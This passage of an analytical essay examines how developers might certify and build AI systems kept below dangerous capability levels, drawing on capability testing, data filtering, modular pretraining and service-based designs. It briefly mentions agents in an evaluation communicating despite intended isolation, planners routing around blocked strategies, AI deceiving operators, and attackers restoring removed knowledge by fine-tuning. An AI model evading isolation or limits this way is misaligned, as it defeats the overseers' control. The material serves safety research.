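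A test's limited range doesn't matter if the safety limit falls well within it. Tasks of up to 16 hours can show that a model exceeds a four-hour limit, but not that it stays below a 40-hour limit, or by what margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring this margin by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. For example, a model that can find a flaw only when told which file contains it is further from carrying out an attack by itself than one that can search a whole program. The tasks have to extend up to the dangerous level to show how much margin remains.

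METR could write longer tasks, but it would need people to attempt them. One attempt at a 270-hour task would take a professional almost seven working weeks, and people often fail even 16-hour tasks. By the time enough people had finished, developers might well have replaced the model.

### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Longer tests still cover only abilities that somebody thought of. Yudkowsky points out that an AI may have options its overseers never considered, which he calls "cognitive uncontainability", and this applies to testers too. Arbital compares the problem to using tenth-century knowledge to set an upper limit on twentieth-century technology.

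The problem arises in fields where further search keeps finding better options. Noughts and crosses isn't such a field, because people can list every possible game. But Arbital notes that in a game against a real person, one player might also distract or bribe the other. A test of the game alone would miss those options, and most of the harms a safety boundary is meant to prevent also involve real people and computers.

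This makes the inability argument partly circular. Testers can be confident that they have listed a system's options if it is weaker than they are, but its weakness is what they are trying to prove. A jagged system might be weaker than the testers in general and still find options in one field that they miss.

Clymer and colleagues propose testing whether a system can plan, reasoning that a poor planner is unlikely to devise a strategy its testers missed. This gives some reassurance, but a system that plans poorly could still find such a strategy through search. The program that beat KataGo found its strategy through practice and would probably have done badly on a test of general planning.

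A more ambitious hope is to measure a few general abilities well enough to predict performance on tasks nobody has tried. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed the rating method that Prunty and colleagues later adapted for employers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used 18 scales, covering both abilities and fields of knowledge, to profile 15 language models on 16,108 questions.

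Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is too weak. They report that their ratings predicted success on individual questions better than two rival methods did, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

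The scales also help to explain failures that have little to do with ability. Ten easy sums marked as one question, with no credit unless all are right, are harder than one easy sum but require no more mathematics. Zhou and colleagues rate this separately as "volume". The distinction matters for a safety test because a model might fail a long exercise through small slips despite having every skill it requires. An attacker could catch those slips by splitting the job into parts and checking each one.

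Prunty and colleagues compare this kind of prediction to a coach concluding that a high jumper who can clear two metres can't clear three. But a jumper with a ladder can get over a three-metre bar, and a model with the right tools may not need the ability that looked too weak. Someone also has to describe a task before anyone can rate it, so the scales can't cover a form of attack that nobody has imagined.

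Small errors in predicting rare successes can also matter. If a method predicts a 1% chance of success on each of 10,000 dangerous tasks and the true chance is 2%, the model will succeed about 200 times instead of 100. An error this small would barely affect most measures of predictive accuracy. General scales may therefore be more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. If they predict that a model would succeed at a dangerous task, testers should try a safe version of it. A predicted failure is a reason to give the task lower priority, but not to leave it out.

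### What a certificate should state

A certificate can still make a claim that others can check if it gives enough detail. The earlier example was a rule that a system may break into no more test networks in 40 hours than the median professional tester did in 2026. The table uses invented figures to show what a certificate for one component might contain under that rule.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
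| Version | One exact model file, with its standard instructions |
| Tools and conditions | A command line and a specified set of hacking programs; no internet access; one copy; up to 50 million tokens for each network |
| Harm covered | Breaking into company networks of five listed types, and no other harm |
| Threshold | 10% of the networks, which is what the median professional achieved in 40 hours |
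| Result | No successes on 300 different networks, which gives an upper bound of 1% |
| Elicitation | Fine-tuning on expert examples; repeated attempts with feedback; 20 attempts with human help; weak remaining growth at the largest budget |
| Margin | Success on only 3% of easier networks, which professionals finish in ten hours |
| Expiry | Six months after testing |
| Retest triggers | A new version, tool or use; a better elicitation method; theft of the model; a relevant incident |

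The first two items matter because a model's abilities depend on the setup it runs in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise concludes that an assessment has to cover the system as configured and the conditions it operates in. If a customer connects this component to the internet or runs 100 copies of it, the certificate no longer applies, and the developer has to test the new setup.

A certificate should name the harm narrowly, even though a broad statement would be more reassuring. The certificate in the table gives no information about persuasion or biological weapons. It also can't rule out an unfamiliar kind of attack on the same networks, so the developer still has to monitor how people use the component.

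The entry on elicitation should be detailed enough for another team to repeat the tests. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets instead of one, since scores at high budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do and scores at low budgets show what almost anybody could do. Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to review the records of individual attempts. A reviewer might find, for example, that the model failed 40 times because of a faulty password in the test software.

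The margin has to allow for improvements that the testers couldn't reproduce. An intelligence service, for instance, might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of ability currently considered dangerous. Based on their estimates, a developer could require that a model trained with 20 times as much computing power would also stay below the threshold, and check this against the trend in its own earlier models. Even that might be too little in some fields, because one combination of techniques improved results on two mathematics tests by as much as a more than 2,000-fold increase in training computing power would.

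Clymer and colleagues compare a safety case's expiry date to certificate renewal in other industries. The case covers a fixed period of use, and extending that period requires a new assessment. They also want auditors to keep checking whether the case still holds and to withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. They propose that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" to find weaknesses before release, so the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial.

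The triggers are needed because much can change in six months. If researchers publish a method that doubles the scores of similar models, the developer should repeat the tests that week. The same applies if the component learns from its users, since it may have gained abilities since the last test.

Expiry and withdrawal work only while the developer can switch the component off. Once anyone can download a model, people can keep using and modifying it after its certificate expires. A certificate for such a model would have to cover every tool people might add and any further training they might give it, for as long as copies exist. The margin would need to be far larger than for a model that stays on the developer's computers.

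## Building systems that stay within human range

Tests can't cover abilities that nobody thought to look for, so it would help to base part of the assurance on how developers build a system. An engineer who knows that a car has a 50-horsepower engine can rule out a speed of 300 miles an hour without testing it on every road. AI has no rating that simple, but researchers have proposed limiting a model's abilities through its training data, the structure of its reasoning, or the way people connect it to other systems.

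### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Language models first learn to predict human text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a passage, and training adjusts it so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Predicting the text might require abilities that none of its writers had, so this training doesn't necessarily limit a model to human level.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that this is wrong, because predicting what somebody writes can be harder than writing it. A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Its author picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8,051, 83, 97". A reader who has seen only 8,051 has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the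 product in a reasonable time.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it takes knowledge of nature as well as of how scientists write. An author may spend days on a paragraph, while the model has a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Writers also make mistakes, and the model has to predict which ones a particular writer will make.

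Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress playing an error-prone character. She can predict and reproduce the character's errors without being equally error-prone herself. Human-like output is therefore weak evidence that a model's ability is no higher than human level, as a safety boundary would require. A model that writes an average student's essay on request may be able to write a much better one.

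He also concluded that it would be surprising if these models thought like people, because they learn a different and harder task. This matters for cognitive emulation, which needs systems that think like people.

One critic agreed that human text sets no ceiling but thought the rest of the argument was faulty. Human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either, since doing it perfectly would require understanding everything observable in the universe. People remain at human level because their time, memory and energy are limited. We therefore can't tell from a task's difficulty what a learner with limited resources will learn from it. For example, people would benefit greatly from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but they don't learn how.

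A learner with limited resources does best by working on whatever improves its predictions most efficiently. Trying to predict people's random slips would mostly waste effort. The most efficient way to predict systematic mistakes may be to imitate the process that causes them, which would make the model's thinking more human in that respect. Training on text could therefore push a model towards human methods in some areas and away from them in others, and researchers would need to look inside the models to find out which areas are which.

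The critic called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it modelled the writing of all humanity, which no single mind could do. Similarly, an online shop's recommendation system serves a hundred million customers, but a person who studied one customer closely would probably choose better for that customer. GPT-4's abilities were also uneven, because despite its breadth it was worse than people at forming general ideas from a few examples.

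Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to refute the claim that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote the text, and the critic accepted that refutation. They still disagreed about how much the training task reveals about the model. I think the critic has the better case. The primes example shows that there is room above human level, but no language model has learned to factor enormous numbers by reading web pages.

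### People and models at predicting text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the same prediction task. Sixty participants read random passages from the web, guessed each next token, and then saw the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. A model 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3 beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

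A single best guess doesn't show how confident the guesser was, so the team also estimated people's perplexity, the measure that OpenAI later favoured for its proposed limits. This requires the probability a person would give to the correct token, and nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens at a time. The team showed 54 people the correct token beside one that a small model had suggested, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. If $h(x)$ is a person's probability for token $x$, the answers give ratios such as $h(x)/h(y)$. All the probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of the correct token $y$ is

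$$h(y) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

The team estimated this sum from a sample of likely tokens. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to people. Many tokens are fragments of words, and the gap in accuracy shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. People are also bad at stating exact probabilities, and the website let them choose from only eleven values. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor of the next token may still be poor at planning.

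GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text, which was its training task, but worse at writing coherent text, which was what its users cared about. The two skills differ because a writer needs only one sensible way to continue a sentence, whereas a predictor has to weigh all of them. GPT-2's skill at prediction was harmless, but it shows that training on human text did not limit even the weak models of that time to human level in every skill.

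Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. The reward may depend on whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, so the model can get it using methods that no person has written down. Self-taught game programs such as KataGo had already surpassed human players this way. The same approach can make a language model better than the human examples it learned from on tasks where a computer can check the result.

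A developer who wanted human data to act as a limit would therefore have to give up most reinforcement learning, and with it much of what makes current models useful for mathematics and programming. The model would still be jagged and have far broader knowledge than any person.

### Small parts and written steps

Cognitive emulation seeks its limit in the way a system's parts are built and connected. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives developers four rules:

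- Build libraries of human-level "macros", supported by small models for particular purposes, instead of relying on the most intelligent model available.
- Avoid autonomous agents and swarms, and keep a person involved when the system builds a module for a new task.
- Break human reasoning into explicit steps, and use the most specific part that can do each one.
- Don't train a whole course of behaviour by trial and error, because nobody understands the process that then shapes the system's goals.

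The fourth rule excludes a good deal of modern reinforcement learning.

A machine that checks prescriptions could follow these rules. Ordinary code would compare the dose with a table of safe doses. A small language model would read the doctor's note and report only whether the note mentions an allergy. More code would combine the two results and record each step. A pharmacist who disagreed with the outcome could find the faulty step and change it. The machine also couldn't work out which politicians have which illnesses, because no part of it would see more than one prescription at a time or be able to report such a finding.

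For larger systems, Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 played the video game *Minecraft* by writing short programs. Voyager kept the programs that worked so later programs could reuse them. It gained skills without any change to the neural network and stored them as code that people can read. Leahy and Alfour want developers to inspect such code before it runs, watch it while it runs, and afterwards study a record of what it did.

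Leahy and Alfour acknowledge that a similar system controlling an ordinary computer's keyboard and mouse would be quite unsafe by default, since nothing would limit what it might learn to do. They think fixing this would take little work, because the system's programs are readable. Voyager's library suggests that it might take more. The library began with sensible programs, such as one for making a chest, and ended with clutter, such as the second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour hope to prevent such clutter with better debugging tools and measures of complexity.

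Tidy programs can still combine in ways nobody intended. A library of 1,000 programs contains 499,500 pairs, and a reviewer can read every program without checking what each pair can do together. Written steps also don't show what happens inside a language model. For example, a line of code that prompts a model for the best plan doesn't show how the model plans or how well.

The fourth phase of the roadmap is meant to address this by having developers teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it learned and how it generalised, and undo the change if the result was not what they intended. Leahy and Alfour speculate about "Empty Language Models", which would learn patterns but no facts until developers added the ones they wanted. They would like, for example, to prevent a model from learning human psychology from the comments programmers leave in their code. That is a sensible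 goal, given how much manipulation depends on modelling people. But it may be impossible to separate patterns from facts cleanly, since a model that has learned how arguments work has already learned something about what convinces people.

By December 2024, Conjecture had a public platform for running these programs and an early version of its programming language, which Leahy and Alfour called a proof of concept. They reported significant progress in the research on teaching but described it as highly speculative. They also said that a true Empty Language Model was too expensive for them to build. The roadmap includes no test in which a system built this way stayed below a stated limit. The "guarantees about what the system will do" that Conjecture had promised remain a design goal.

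If the method worked, it would come closer than any other to a human-shaped profile, because a person could take each step. Developers would need a lot of time, and they would have to do without abilities that nobody can write down, or get them from a language model. Conjecture accepts that its systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, and says this is the aim. But the limit could fail very easily, because someone could replace a small model with a much stronger one by changing a single line, and all the written steps would look the same.

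### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also keep a particular kind of knowledge out of a model without changing its methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for some models and removed documents on worrying topics before training the others.

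The filter had two stages. A simple program searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list, and let more than 90% through without further checks. A small language model then checked whether the remaining documents were really about dangerous topics. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For the main part of the training text, the team removed everything the word list caught, 8.42% of the documents, to be cautious. They compared the one-stage and two-stage filters on the last 50 billion tokens.

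The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about facts that were related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where a model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

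The filtered models' resistance to retraining was more impressive. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics. Circuit breaking, the method used for comparison, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

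This is useful evidence for an inability argument. Developers know roughly what they left out, and fine-tuning doesn't easily restore it, though it often recovers an ability that a model has but doesn't show. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since an attacker who can run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle, because creating the harmless test and its datasets had cost more than $200,000.

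Filtering failed when the team gave the models the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary first. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from doing this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning and the summaries.

The filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a model adds little if its user could find and read the same document. That is reassuring when the answer is in one summary, but less so when an expert would have to combine fifty papers to get it. A filtered model that can search the web may do the expert's work, so the filter also needs restrictions on tools. An Empty Language Model would have the same weakness, because its makers would design it to learn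 facts that people supply.

Filtering also seems to work against only some dangers. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering would do little against persuasion or planning, which appear in almost everything people write. A model might also learn to break into computers through practice, without reading about it.

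### More precise removal

A document can be harmless apart from one sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of an article on growing plants in water that briefly mentions food poisoning. The paper's filter removes individual tokens, so the model can still learn about the plants. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

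With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, and one filtered model generated an explanation that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology and no worse at unrelated subjects.

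The effect increased with the size of the model, which is encouraging because developers would want to use the method on much larger models. But the figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts text, and is weak evidence of how much harder it would be to cause harm with the model. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover the missing knowledge, as a share of their original training.

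Rathi and Radford could still teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models could identify a question as medical but were bad at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer who filters out a whole field therefore can't easily let the model answer questions about only the harmless parts of it.

The people who most need the removed knowledge often have good reasons for it, as a vaccine laboratory does with virology. Training a separate model for each kind of customer would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a cheaper way to produce several capability profiles. They add small modules to each layer of a neural network, one for each sensitive subject. Text about viruses always changes the virology module but changes the shared core of the network only some of the time, so much of the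 specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_{\text{core}}$ is the shared part, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a single training run gives $2^4 = 16$ possible profiles.

The team tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The results were close to those of separately filtered models. Producing five profiles took a fifth of the computing power needed for five separate training runs.

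For example, in an easier experiment with children's stories, a score of 1 means a model predicts a type of story as well as a fully trained normal model, and 0.61 means it does only as well as a normal model 61% of the way through training.

| Type of story | Separately filtered models | One model with modules |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Special topics left in | 0.96 | 0.95 |
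| Stories about deadlines, when removed | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The scores for the removed topic are well above zero, probably because a model can learn a lot about one children's story from others. Dangerous subjects also overlap with harmless ones. A model trained on programming and computer networks has learned much of what hacking requires, even without the cybersecurity module.

Roland and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would restore what they had removed, but they used only about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues. They expect a more determined attacker to recover part of it. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on a leading model.

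Modules have an advantage over filtering when some labels are wrong, as some always will be in a huge collection of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that training can still direct part of a harmful document's effect into the removable module even if someone has mislabelled the document as harmless. Roland and colleagues also found that modules removed knowledge far better than filtering when only some of the data had labels.

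All these methods deliberately weaken a model in specific areas, so it may become safer by becoming more jagged. They don't reduce its other abilities, including any dangerous ones that nobody listed as targets.

### Keeping powerful properties apart

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the long essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the idea of a single human level. He proposes avoiding systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. Autonomy here means acting without help or supervision, generality means the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence means how well it does them.

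A system could still have one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better than people at one task but doesn't act on its predictions. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. An assistant that answers questions on every subject is general, and may be very intelligent, but it acts only when asked. Keep the Future Human describes full AGI as a system that has all three properties and could run a company by itself. It contrasts this with "Tool AI", which would combine narrow and general systems under guaranteed human control and help people make decisions.

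This rule allows narrow systems to exceed human ability by any amount, so it permits calculators and search engines. Its main drawback is that it rules out systems that could complete large projects alone, which are the ones that would speed up research the most.

The rule still needs a threshold for each of the three properties, and someone has to measure them. It also gives little protection against a malicious user, who can supply the autonomy and generality that a narrow system lacks. Autonomy is particularly easy to add, because a customer can turn an assistant into an agent with a short program that carries out the assistant's suggestions and reports back the results. Guaranteed control would prevent this, but the developer would still have to achieve it.

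*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and some would develop new services. Together they could do almost anything, without any single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them.

A service may be superhuman in this scheme. Drexler's example is translation, which could be superintelligent and remain safe. He argues that a translator can know a great deal about the world without becoming dangerous, because limiting its task doesn't require limiting its knowledge. Developers don't need to understand its inner workings to constrain it, because they can restrict the information and resources that cross its boundary.

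Unlike Drexler's approach, Conjecture's cognitive emulation requires understanding the parts and keeping them at human level. Drexler's approach is far easier to apply to existing neural networks. It also makes up for a weakness of data filtering, because a boundary can keep out documents that would restore a filtered model's missing knowledge. But a chemistry service that can't read new papers is less helpful to chemists.

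Drexler thinks people lose little overall by using AI services instead of all-purpose agents. He argues that such agents offer no compelling value over a good set of services, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Companies have since given agents long engineering projects, such as the 11-day port of Bun. These projects show that customers value systems that can keep working without them, though delegating engineering work isn't the same as delegating strategy.

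Drexler warns that services could help malicious people, or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of control. He says researchers need to learn more about how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging when services work together. He also argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated, which is a reason to check that barriers work. But those agents were all taking part in the same evaluation, and cooperation might be harder for services with different tasks and little shared information.

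### When a built-in limit breaks

A system held back by a limit may become much more capable all at once if the limit is removed or breaks. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry warns that limited AGIs may have such unused potential, which it calls "capability overhangs". Developers can watch for trouble at each stage when a system improves gradually, but removing a limit can skip those stages.

Built-in limits often leave a system with one weak step among several strong ones, as in the earlier example of a five-step project. This pattern makes a sudden jump in capability most likely. If a system was held back only by a missing piece of knowledge, someone could supply it in an afternoon.

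This danger is greater when the limit is easier to undo. A model with removable modules is the worst case if the modules are stored with it, because a thief who copies everything can switch them on immediately. Storing the sensitive modules on separate computers would help. A model trained on filtered data never learned most of the removed material, so a thief would have to find suitable text and train the model further, or give it documents each time. Limits on tools, copies and connections take no work to undo once a thief runs the model elsewhere.

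A capable system might also find its own way round a limit. Arbital notes that if developers block one strategy in a system that plans towards a goal, the system may turn to the most similar strategy left open. For instance, a planner without internet access might ask a user to look something up or to run a program on another computer. Blocking strategies one by one works less well as the planner improves, because a better planner can find more alternatives than its developers can think of.

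Arbital's entry also mentions a type of limited AI that is less able to model human minds, which would make it worse at deceiving its operators. This limit would be valuable, but it is hard to see how to build it into a language model, which learns from text that people wrote about themselves and one another.

Before relying on a limit, developers can at least test how dangerous the system would be without it, in a secure setting with its modules switched on, its tools connected and the missing documents supplied. If the system is still harmless, a broken limit would matter little. If it is dangerous, its safety depends on the limit holding, and the developer has to protect the model file and the separate modules as carefully as it would an unrestricted system.
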